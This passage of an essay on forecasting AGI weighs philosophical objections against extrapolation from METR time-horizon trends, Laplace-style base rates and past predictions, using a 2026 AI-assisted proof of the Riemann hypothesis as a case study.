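Even if the difference is one of degree, it is large. No well-tested theory connects a cheap computer with the brain's processing power to a machine that can think, the way physics connects carbon dioxide to temperature. The forecaster has to assume that enough computing power with roughly today's methods produces general intelligence, which Larson and Deutsch deny.

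Masrani also accepted some predictions about future knowledge, despite his remark about 50 years. A critic had pointed out that before tossing a coin, anyone can say there is a 50% chance that they will soon know it landed heads. Masrani answered that this predicts only that people will have some knowledge, not what the knowledge will be. He added that saying physicists will one day unify quantum mechanics with general relativity is very different from describing the theory. The claim that "we will have AGI in the next 50 years" doesn't describe how to build AGI either, so by Masrani's own distinction it is not nonsensical, though it may be a bad forecast.

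### Predicting a win without predicting the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, uses chess to defend this kind of prediction in *Belief in Intelligence*. A weak player cannot predict Garry Kasparov's next move. The best they can do is guess the move that looks strongest to them, and they would make the same guess for a lesser grandmaster. Yet they can be fairly confident that Kasparov will win.

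Chess ratings make this precise. The expected share of the points for the stronger player is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the difference between the two ratings and a draw counts as half a point. Kasparov's highest rating was 2851. Against a grandmaster rated 2500, the formula gives about 0.88, without using any information about the moves.

One of Deutsch's supporters has replied that small amounts of new knowledge in a limited field are predictable, unlike new kinds of knowledge. This reply has some merit, because the 88% comes from a huge number of games under the same rules, and AGI research has no such record. Kasparov also cannot win from every position. He could not beat a beginner if he had only a king left. Similarly, the skill of AI researchers is a reason to expect AGI only if they already have what they need or can get it.

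### What AGI does and how it works

If AGI means a machine that does nearly everything people do with their minds, the concept seems as additive as "flying machine", because people can form it from concepts they already have. MacIntyre's argument therefore does not rule out predicting that AGI will come.

If today's methods, with more computing power and a steady supply of modest improvements, are enough to produce AGI, a forecaster can say that it will come and roughly how. The forecaster can also use the rate of progress to estimate when, much as the planners of the Human Genome Project did.

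Suppose instead that AGI needs a radically new idea. We could still reasonably expect somebody to have it eventually, since brains already produce general intelligence and many capable people are looking. But nobody could say beforehand how the machine would work, and its arrival date would depend on when someone had the idea. A forecaster could rely only on how often such ideas have appeared in other fields, which would support a very wide range of dates.

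Nobody knows for certain which of these situations they are in, so a forecast has to combine them:

P(AGI by 2035) = q·a + (1 − q)·b

Here q is the probability that known methods are enough, a is the probability of AGI by 2035 if they are, and b is the probability if they are not. With invented values of 60% for q, 70% for a and 15% for b, the overall probability of AGI by 2035 is 48%. Someone who agrees about a and b but puts q at 20% gets 26%. If 2035 passes without AGI, the forecaster who put q at 60% should lower it to about 35%.

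Deutsch would object most to b, because it isn't derived from any explanation. But leaving b out in effect sets it to zero, which also needs a reason. It is better to use a rough estimate of b and label it as one.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians have just lived through a clear example of a discovery that people could describe but did not know how to make. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a limit on how irregular the prime numbers can be. One modern version is

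|π(x) − li(x)| < √x · ln(x) / 8π, for every x from 2,657 upwards.

On the left, π(x) is the number of primes up to x, and li(x) is a smooth estimate of that number. (On the right, π is 3.14159…) There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion. The estimate is off by about 38,000, and the limit is about 1.1 million. Computers can check individual values like this one, but a proof has to cover all of them.

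On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. He released the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The proof is 17 million lines long, probably more than people had ever written in Lean, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). The Lean community confirmed the proof the next day. Two programs compared what Alpöge and Claude had proved with a statement of the hypothesis already in Lean's public library, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). So mathematicians had described this discovery exactly enough for a computer to recognise it before anyone knew the proof.

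They were also fairly sure of the answer. On the forecasting site Metaculus, *Will the Riemann Hypothesis be proved true* gave a 92% chance that the hypothesis would turn out true if anyone settled it by 2100.

Their predicted dates were much less accurate. In 1919 David Hilbert gave a lecture on three unsolved problems: the Riemann hypothesis, Fermat's Last Theorem and whether 2^√2 is transcendental, meaning that it solves no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. According to an unsourced story in Wikipedia's *Hilbert's seventh problem*, he told the audience that none of them would live to see a proof that 2^√2 is transcendental. In the usual telling, he expected the Riemann hypothesis to be proved first. By 1934 Aleksandr Gelfond had settled a general question that includes 2^√2, as Scientific American recounts. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, and the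 Riemann hypothesis is still unproved.

Around the end of 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was December 2059. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the site's forecast was still in the 2040s in July 2026 and about 2035 just before the announcement. He adds that many forecasters rarely update their numbers, so they probably expected a proof somewhat earlier than 2035, though not close to 2026.

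Some of the probabilities look better than the median dates. The online market *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* gave a 14% chance, or about one in seven, to a proof of any kind in time, including 8% for one by people and AI together. To count, a proof also had to be published in a leading journal. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) asked about any of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. Its median was 2035, but forecasters put 26.5% on a date before 2030, which the median alone doesn't show.

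There were some signs that a proof might be near, but they were hard to interpret. Riemann's original version proposes that the points where a certain function equals zero all lie on one line, apart from some easy cases. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), published on 10 August, reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, but had raised the share of these points that mathematicians could prove were on the line. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged that the problem was "no closer to being solved". On 19 October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that AI had proved a weaker version, which keeps the points out of a strip at the edge of the region where they could lie. Anyone waiting for this natural intermediate step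 would have been right to do so, but it gave only about a month's notice of the full proof.

It is not clear whether the proof needed a radically new concept. In an account quoted by Mowshowitz, Alpöge says he combined two ideas from a simpler problem and steered Claude towards a similar setting for the real one, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. The argument descends from one that mathematicians had already used on an easier relative of the hypothesis. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio as saying that it draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. This suggests that the proof combines an enormous number of existing ideas, but nobody yet understands all of it. Alpöge's attempt to write it out for people ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called the result an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics.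 It Will Change Everything*). Forecasters in 2025 had little chance of knowing what kind of idea the proof would need, since experts still cannot tell now that they have the proof.

AGI differs from the Riemann hypothesis in ways that matter for forecasting. The hypothesis might have been false or impossible to prove, whereas the brain shows that general intelligence is possible. But no program can confirm overnight that a machine is an AGI, and people who can't agree on whether AGI has arrived will also have trouble judging how far away it is.

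### Whether known methods are enough

Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky as saying that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. Whether this holds for making better AI depends on how much of AI research people can test quickly and clearly. A program can check a proof, but it is harder to check whether a research question is worth asking, or whether an odd result is a discovery or a mistake.

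AI already does much of the routine work of AI research and development. Clark (2026) argues in *Import AI 455* that AI can automate a major part of it, since models now write code and, increasingly, the tests for that code. The research group Epoch AI has divided the work of an AI company's researchers into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. This list makes the remaining work easier to measure, although a single task that AI cannot do might delay all the others.

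The inventive part of the work is harder to measure. One possible test would be to ask a model for a training method as good as one that people had recently invented and the model had never seen. But once people publish a method, later models can learn about it, which would make them a bit like somebody in MacIntyre's story who had already seen a wheel.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a study that avoided this problem. The researchers gave AI agents six days and a large computing budget to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers, then asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both answers.

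This was a very small study of models that may soon be out of date. Claude failed at the Riemann hypothesis in August and helped to prove it in November, so one failure by an AI system is weak evidence of a lasting limit. But the proof is also weak evidence about research whose answers are harder to check. The recent successes did not come from scale alone. Since GPT-4, companies have also trained models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers and let them work for much longer. These methods were new in 2023 but are now known, and people arrived at them largely by combining existing ideas. A very low value of q is therefore much harder to defend than it was when Larson wrote his book. A value close to 100% would need evidence that AI can also do the inventive part of AI research, and there is little evidence of that so far.

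### What Larson and Deutsch would need to revise

Larson told Moritz that AI systems cannot handle novelty because they work only from what they have already seen, but this is now wrong as a general claim. Counterexamples include the Riemann proof and an OpenAI model's solution in September to another Millennium problem, about the equations that describe flowing fluids, which Scientific American reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. Alpöge points to a step in the Riemann proof where Claude proposed a chain of transformations whose length grows with the square root of the numbers involved. He expected this to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". Guessing that such a strange step might work looks a lot like abduction.

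Larson could reply that Lean catches bad guesses in mathematics, and that explaining one surprising event in the outside world is harder. That may be true, but he claimed that there is no bridge at all between induction and abduction. Even if they are different kinds of inference, it doesn't follow that a system trained on examples will never learn to do abduction. Evolution works by blind trial and error, and it produced brains that do abduction.

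Larson's claim about self-improvement also needs revising. He attributes to the mathematician John von Neumann the view that a machine can improve itself only at random, because otherwise it would already have to contain the blueprint of the better machine. But in his lectures on self-reproducing machines, von Neumann held that above a certain level of complexity a machine could build others more complex than itself. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaZero, starting with only the rules of chess, became better than the best existing chess program after playing against itself for less than a day. Nobody had given it a blueprint for playing that well. It improved by trying moves and keeping what worked, which is neither following a plan nor acting purely at random. Larson is still right that nobody has seen a machine repeatedly improve its own general intelligence. He also told Moritz that ChatGPT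 had surprised him and that one should "never say never".

Deutsch and his followers hold that today's programs do not create explanations, and that AGI will have to wait until philosophers understand how people create them. The Riemann proof does not refute this, because although mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true, they mostly do not know why. The October proof of the weaker version is a more serious difficulty. Quanta Magazine reports that human experts have unpacked it, and that one mathematician called its implications "staggering". So an AI system has produced ideas that people can learn from, without philosophers first having to explain creativity. A follower of Deutsch could still point out that people chose the problem, and that no AI system has yet come up with anything like Darwin's theory of evolution.

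Deutsch's doubts about probabilities have held up better. In about twelve months, forecasters moved their predicted date for the Riemann proof more than twenty years earlier, and they were still nine years too late. Mowshowitz also reports that within about a week of the proof, prediction markets raised the chance of someone settling P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 from 5% to over 50%, which he considers an overreaction. People with a good explanation of how such discoveries happen would not have changed their minds so much. But Deutsch claims that nobody can do better, and a few bad forecasts cannot establish that. Testing his claim would require many forecasts about many different discoveries, scored against what happened.

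## Trends and base rates as grounds for a date

A forecaster who does not know how an AGI would work can still try to predict when it will arrive. One method is to measure how fast AI is improving and extrapolate the trend to a level that seems good enough. The other is to start from a base rate, which is how often comparable efforts have succeeded. Neither method requires describing the missing idea, so the arguments of Popper and MacIntyre do not rule them out, but both depend on choices that can change the predicted date by years.

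### The length of task AI can complete

Many forecasters start from a graph by the evaluation group METR. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the *AI 2027* team has called the graph the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI.

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person needs to do it. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it hires professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI model then attempts each task six times, and a program marks the results. METR fits a curve to them:

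log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β·log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of succeeding at a task that takes a person time t, α reflects how capable the model is, and β is how fast p falls as tasks get longer. The model's "50% time horizon" is the value of t at which p is one half. GPT-5's was about two hours and 17 minutes. This is a measure of how long the tasks take people, not how long GPT-5 could work alone. GPT-5's chance of success also varied between tasks of similar length. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

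Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching about 110 minutes with OpenAI's o3. They expected AI to automate many month-long tasks within five years if their results carried over to real software work.

The pace has since picked up. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, gives a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019, but 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Part of the apparent speed-up came from a change of tasks, because the old set gave 165 days since 2023. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*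 that the newest models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months. If the seven-month trend had continued from o3, the horizon would have been between nine and ten hours when GPT-6 Astra came out in September.

Forecasters who relied on the longer trend therefore expected too little progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that a January prediction of a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year already seemed much too low by March.

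### From the curve to a date

If the horizon is now h and doubles every D months, it will reach a higher level H after

D × log₂(H / h) months.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the software business, extends METR's trend line to a working month of 167 hours and a working year of 2,000 hours. It calls the resulting dates extrapolation, not a forecast of when AI will replace products. Going from 40 hours to 2,000 takes 5.6 doublings, or about 20 months at the current rate. The table starts from 40 hours in September 2026 and adds a longer threshold of ten working years.

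| Horizon to reach | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 5 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | April 2027 | July 2027 | November 2027 |
| One working year | May 2028 | January 2029 | December 2029 |
| Ten working years | May 2029 | May 2030 | November 2031 |

A forecaster who assumes a doubling time of five months instead of 3.6 will predict a date eight months later for reaching one working year. If the forecaster also raises the threshold to ten working years, the predicted date is two years later than the original.

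Errors in the current horizon are large, but they matter less than one might expect. METR put one model's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra cites a range of 5.3 to 66 hours for it. METR had few tasks that long, and as of January it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that it thought would take them eight hours or more. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that errors in the human times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, which would shift a forecast date by about four months at the current rate. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

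Reliability matters more, since an employer would not keep someone who failed at half of all assignments. According to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays reaching a given task length by two doublings, which was 14 months on the old trend and would be about seven now. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. As a rough guide, if a model is equally likely to go wrong in each minute of a task, counted in human time, its 99% horizon is about 1/69 of its 50% horizon. A model with a 50% chance of completing a week's work would then be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 35 minutes. Reaching 99% on a week's work would take six more doublings, or 22 months at the current rate.

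The formula also assumes that every doubling is equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's 228 tasks and found it wrong for the shorter ones. Tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them thirty. Raising the horizon from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than raising it from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The doublings from a week to a year might be harder or easier than the recent ones. A year-long project may need few skills beyond those a month-long one needs, or it may need a kind of learning on the job that today's models lack.

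Finally, someone has to choose which horizon counts as AGI. The phrase "most intellectual tasks" doesn't imply a particular number of hours, and nearly all of METR's tasks involve computers. The usual argument is that a system able to do a year of software work could also do AI research and so produce whatever was still missing. That may be right, but the graph does not test this claim about AI research.

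### Clean tasks and messy work

METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do a professional's eight-hour workday. The people it times are like new hires, who don't know the project and so take longer than someone on the team would. The tasks also come with clear instructions and an automatic test of success, which most jobs lack, and METR found that models did worse on messier tasks.

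The November update included some tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's trend with figures from OpenAI and Google on how well AI does their own staff's work. Extrapolating the trend puts the best models' 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which is therefore about 12 minutes.

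If real work stayed 133 times harder but models improved on it at the same rate, the gap would add only seven doublings to the forecast. With a time horizon that starts at 26.7 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, models would be 80% reliable on a year's work in mid-2028. Starting from 12 minutes, they would reach that point in 2030, or in 2034 if the doubling time were seven months. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend implies, so even 2034 could be too early.

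Critics have replied that some of the tasks in the companies' data may be impossible. If more than a fifth of the tasks that staff hand over cannot be done by anyone, no model will ever reach an 80% success rate. The companies' figures are closer to what a forecaster wants to know, but they cover only a few months, while METR's cover seven years.

### Moore's law and a trend that stopped

Defenders of extrapolation usually cite Moore's law to answer the usual objection that trends stop. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year and predicted that this would continue for another ten years. In 1975 he changed the rate to every two years. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, and Nvidia's H100 chip of 2022 had 80 billion. That is 25 doublings in 51 years, almost exactly one every two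 years.

Chip makers sustained Moore's law by treating it as a target and spending more and more to meet it; nothing in physics required it to hold. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that each doubling of chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. A trend can therefore last for decades without being a law of nature, if people are willing and able to keep paying for it.

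Another trend in the same industry did stop. Intel's 8086 processor ran at 5 million cycles a second in 1978, and its fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 billion in 2004, so speeds doubled about every 2.7 years for 26 years. Extending that trend to 2026 gives about 1,000 billion cycles a second. The fastest ordinary processors today run at about six billion, because chips that ran much faster would overheat. A forecaster in 2003 could not have told from the two graphs which trend would continue, but an engineer who knew how much heat the chips gave off might have guessed.

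METR's graph would show little warning of a similar limit. Suppose the horizon follows an S-shaped curve that will level off at 400 hours. By the time an unlimited exponential would have reached 40 hours, the S-curve would be at about 36, and METR's measurements are far too imprecise to tell the two apart. Whether the trend continues depends on whether the conditions behind it last, as Popper said of trends in general. One condition is rapid growth in spending on computing power. Another is that companies have been putting a growing share of that spending into training by trial and error, and that share cannot grow forever.

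The trend could also get faster. METR's study of Anthropic found that AI there was improving about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports a range of 1.3 to 3 times for this estimate. For the next year or two, continued growth near the recent rate seems a better guess than a sudden stop, if only because the trend has lasted seven years. Over ten years, the guess is much weaker and could be far off in either direction.

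### Laplace's rule

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, instead ignores how good AI has become. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College founded AI as a field. Each year this person hears how much effort researchers have put in and that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson asks what probability they should give to AGI arriving in the coming years.

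Davidson starts with a rule by Pierre-Simon Laplace, the same mathematician who imagined the all-knowing intelligence. Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen on every day so far. Treat each year of AI research as a trial with some fixed but unknown chance of success, and assume at first that every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n failures, the probability that the next trial also fails is

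(n + 1) / (n + 2).

To find the probability that the next m trials all fail, multiply the fractions for each of them. Every numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, which leaves (n + 1) / (n + m + 1). The chance of at least one success is therefore

m / (n + m + 1).

From 1956 to 2026 there were 70 years without AGI. The chance of AGI within ten more years is then 10/81, or about 12%, and within 25 years it is 25/96, or about 26%. Counting in months instead of years gives a ten-year chance of 120/961, which is also about 12%.

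Davidson points out a serious problem with these figures. In 1956, with n at zero, the rule gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% within ten. Some of the founders were optimistic, but that much optimism was unjustified. The seemingly neutral assumption that every yearly chance of success is equally likely implies that AGI would probably be very easy to develop.

Davidson therefore replaces the 50% with a lower first-year chance, 1/X. In the version he prefers, the formula becomes m / (n + m + X − 1), which is Laplace's rule when X is 2. He chooses X by considering how often similar projects have succeeded, such as a serious scientific field's attempts to build an ambitious but feasible technology. His range is 100 to 1,000, with 300 in the middle. Counting from 2026, an X of 300 gives about a 3% chance of AGI within ten years and 6% within 25. An X of 100 gives about 6% and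 13%.

Seventy years of failure change these numbers very little. With X at 300, the chance for the next year falls from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370. At least in Davidson's framework, people who put the chance of AGI by 2036 well below 5% therefore cannot justify that estimate mainly by the failures so far. They must think that in 1956 it was already reasonable to expect AGI to take hundreds or thousands of years.

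### Counting something other than years

AI research in 1960 involved a few dozen people and very slow computers, so it is odd to count that year and 2026 as one trial each. Davidson also tries defining trials by researchers' work and computing power.

In the late 1950s, training one of the first learning machines took around a million arithmetic operations. Training the largest models today takes something like 10²⁷, about 70 doublings more. If each doubling is a trial, n is still 70. But the computing power used to train the largest models has recently doubled about twice a year, and if that continues, the next ten years will contain 20 trials instead of ten. Laplace's rule then gives a probability of 20/91, or 22%, compared with 12% when each year is a trial.

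Researchers can make an even larger difference. Suppose that AI researchers do as much work in the next ten years as in the whole of the last seventy. If each year of one person's work is a trial, then m equals n, and the rule gives almost exactly 50%. (Nobody has settled whether to count the work of AI agents, which would raise the figure further.)

Davidson's own results differ less, because he adjusts the chance of success on the first trial for each way of counting trials. His central estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036 are 4% when counting years, 8% when counting researchers' work and 15% when counting computing power. These rise to 12%, 25% and 28% if he assumes that AGI is fairly easy and that serious work began only in 2000. He then combines the methods, gives a 10% initial weight to AGI being impossible, and arrives at 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

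The range reflects how much judgment goes into the answer. A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a guide to the report, calls the framework useless because nobody can say what the "first trial" for AGI was or how likely it was to succeed. Davidson replies that the trials need not be real. Setting X at 300 means that in 1956 AGI had about an even chance of taking more than 300 years, and people can debate that claim without believing in trials.

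This answers the commenter, but the mathematics adds little. The formula only makes a person's estimates for different years consistent with each other, and the person still has to supply the 300.

### How long famous conjectures stay open

One way to choose such a number is to look at problems with a known history. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, by Bergal for the research group AI Impacts, describes a list of conjectures collected from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated in 2020, with the dates when each was proposed and settled. Many were still open. Leaving those out would understate how long conjectures take to settle, so the researchers estimated, for each age, what share of the conjectures still open were then settled.

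The results fit a half-life of 117 years: about half of the conjectures were still open after 117 years, and a quarter after 234. A conjecture with this half-life has about a 6% chance of being settled in any ten years and 14% in any 25, roughly half the chances that Laplace's rule gives for AGI. With a constant half-life, a problem that has been open for 70 years is as likely to be settled next year as a new one, while Laplace's rule lowers the chance with each year that passes without success.

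The list has biases, as Bergal acknowledges. People may remember an old conjecture mainly because somebody proved it, and a conjecture that is resolved within a month may never become famous. It is also unclear how much developing AGI resembles resolving a conjecture. The comparison makes more sense if AGI depends on a few hard theoretical problems than if it depends on engineering and money.

The Riemann hypothesis was 167 years old when Alpöge and Claude proved it, which is quite ordinary for this list. But two of the six Millennium Prize Problems still open at the start of 2026 were solved that year. With a half-life of 117 years, the chance of two or more being solved in one year is about 1 in 2,000. That figure overstates the surprise a little, since nobody would do this calculation after an uneventful year.

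Less famous problems show the same change. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AI models solved over half of a set of research problems called First Proof. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, Fields medalist Timothy Gowers describes two occasions when GPT 5.6 Pro solved, on its first attempt, a problem he had spent considerable time on.

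So the old rate is probably no longer a good forecast for mathematics. The new rate is still unknown, because less than a year of results is too little to fit a half-life, and AI may be solving the problems that suit it best before it slows down. The old rate still describes fairly well how long hard problems took when people worked on them without much help. It would remain relevant to AGI if AGI needs ideas that today's AI cannot help find. If AI can help, counting calendar years is a mistake for the same reason as in Davidson's report: each year now contains far more research than the one before.

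### A number made from ignorance

Laplace's rule seems to produce knowledge from nothing. Someone who knows only that AGI has not arrived in 70 years can use it to calculate a 12% chance that AGI will arrive in the next ten, without knowing anything about brains, computers or algorithms. Deutsch would say that this number is meaningless because it doesn't come from an explanation.

Davidson's 8% is a poor estimate for anyone who knows more, just as Laplace's rule is a poor way for an astronomer to predict sunrises. Davidson presents it as a starting point, to be adjusted for evidence it leaves out, such as METR's graph. If the recent progress is five times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 as in one where it does not, a forecaster who began at 8% should move to about 30%. If the progress is only twice as likely, the answer is 15%, and if it is twenty times as likely, 63%. The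 answer depends on how much weight the forecaster gives to the trend, which Davidson's base rate does not determine.

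## Individual predictions of machine intelligence since 1950

People were predicting dates for machine intelligence before the field had a name, and many of those dates have now passed. Most of the famous optimists were decades too early, though machines later did several of the things these optimists had promised. Some sceptics were wrong by just as much in the other direction.

### Turing's fifty years

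Turing (1950) proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years computers with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits would play it so well that an average interrogator would have at most a "70 per cent chance of making the right identification" after five minutes of questioning.

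Turing was right about the hardware. A billion binary digits is about 125 megabytes, and ordinary home computers had that much by 2000, but no program could yet play the game well enough. In 2014 a program posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy fooled 10 of 30 judges, which technically met the standard, though few researchers were impressed. HowStuffWorks' *How Alan Turing and His Test Became AI Legend* recounts a more convincing result from 2025, when researchers at UC San Diego reported that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had effectively passed. When the researchers told the model to play a particular kind of person, interrogators picked it as the human 73% of the time. The capability Turing predicted therefore arrived 14 or 25 years late, depending on which result one accepts.

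Turing also expected that by the end of the century people could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted", which is still not true. In a 1952 BBC radio discussion, he gave a longer timeline for a harder test, saying it would take at least 100 years for a machine to stand a chance if the interrogator could ask anything. According to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, this discussion contains his last recorded statements on the subject.

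### The founders of AI

In 1955, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed the Dartmouth workshop, with the goals of making machines use language, form concepts, solve problems "now reserved for humans" and improve themselves. They thought ten well-chosen scientists working together for a summer could make "a significant advance" on at least one of these goals.

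*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) counts the Dartmouth proposal as one of the most plausible predictions ever to go badly wrong. The organisers had built working computers and had a record of turning complicated problems into simple models. Computers could already do arithmetic that was beyond all but very skilled people, and nobody had yet learned that following a conversation would be far harder for them. But the verdict seems harsh, since the proposal promised only an advance, and Allen Newell and Herbert Simon brought a program to the workshop that could prove theorems in logic. The organisers' main mistake was to make the remaining work sound too easy. The computer Rochester had designed for IBM had 73,728 bits of memory, about 1/14,000 of what Turing thought the imitation game would need.

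Simon and Newell were much more specific. On 14 November 1957 Simon gave an after-dinner address in Pittsburgh, which the two published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Their best-known prediction, reproduced in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, was that a computer would be "the world's chess champion" within ten years if it was allowed to compete. They also predicted that within ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, a computer would write music that critics valued, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

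None of the four predictions had come true by 1967. In 1968 the best chess programs were still well below master level, according to AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell*. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997, so the chess prediction took 40 years instead of ten. In 1996 a program proved a conjecture in algebra that had been open for about sixty years, and AI's mathematical results of 2026 meet the theorem prediction under almost any interpretation. By the 1990s a program by the composer David Cope was writing imitations of Bach that listeners mistook for Bach's own work, though their value to critics is a matter of taste. Only the psychology prediction looks wrong about what would happen as well as when, because most psychologists still don't state their theories as programs.

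In the same address, Simon said that in a "visible future" machines would be able to handle every kind of problem the human mind had dealt with, but he gave no date. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) described that future as still "some distance" away.

Simon's most quoted prediction is that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". People usually cite it from a 1965 book, but Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, dates it to 1960, which makes the deadline 1980 rather than 1985. Muehlhauser also doubts that Simon meant anything like AGI. In the same passage, Simon wrote that people would keep a comparative advantage in work on rough ground, in some unstructured problem-solving and in services that depend on meeting face to face.

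This defence only partly works. In economics, people can have a comparative advantage in a job that machines do better, as long as the machines' lead is even larger in other jobs. Simon could therefore expect people to keep working and still mean "any work" literally. He predicted that machines would be technically capable of doing everything by 1980, though not that they would do it all more cheaply than people. His prediction about technical capability was wrong by at least 46 years. His view of which jobs would be hardest to automate has proved much more accurate.

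Minsky said in 1961 that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within his lifetime. They had not done so when he died in 2016. In 1967 he wrote more definitely that in a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". If a generation is thirty years, he meant 1997, when a computer could beat Kasparov at chess but computers could not yet follow a children's story. His description fits 2026 far better, though AI still has obvious gaps.

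A third quotation is probably not Minsky's. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach reported in *Life* magazine that Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Muehlhauser finds other reasons to distrust the article. In it, Darrach calls Turing "Ronald" and describes a robot hurrying from office to office when it could barely travel down a straight corridor. Darrach also reported in the article that other researchers commonly said "give us 15 years", so that claim may be unreliable too.

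In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codes, guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", putting its arrival between 1972 and 1989, if it happened within a century at all. In 1962 he predicted that machines would be able to take over the hardest scientific problems in 1978. By 1970 his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" was 1994, give or take ten years. Good was unusual in stating his uncertainty, but his ranges were still too narrow.

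### Vinge, Kurzweil and Hinton

In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vernor Vinge wrote, "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence". No such intelligence existed by 2023, though someone could argue that the means to create it did. Vinge added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. It did not happen before 2005, and 2030 has not yet passed.

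Ray Kurzweil's deadline has also not yet passed. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* made predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, and he has kept to the claim that "a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029". If five minutes of typed conversation is enough, a computer has already passed. But in 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 on a much stricter version, in which judges question each candidate for two hours. That bet runs until the end of 2029.

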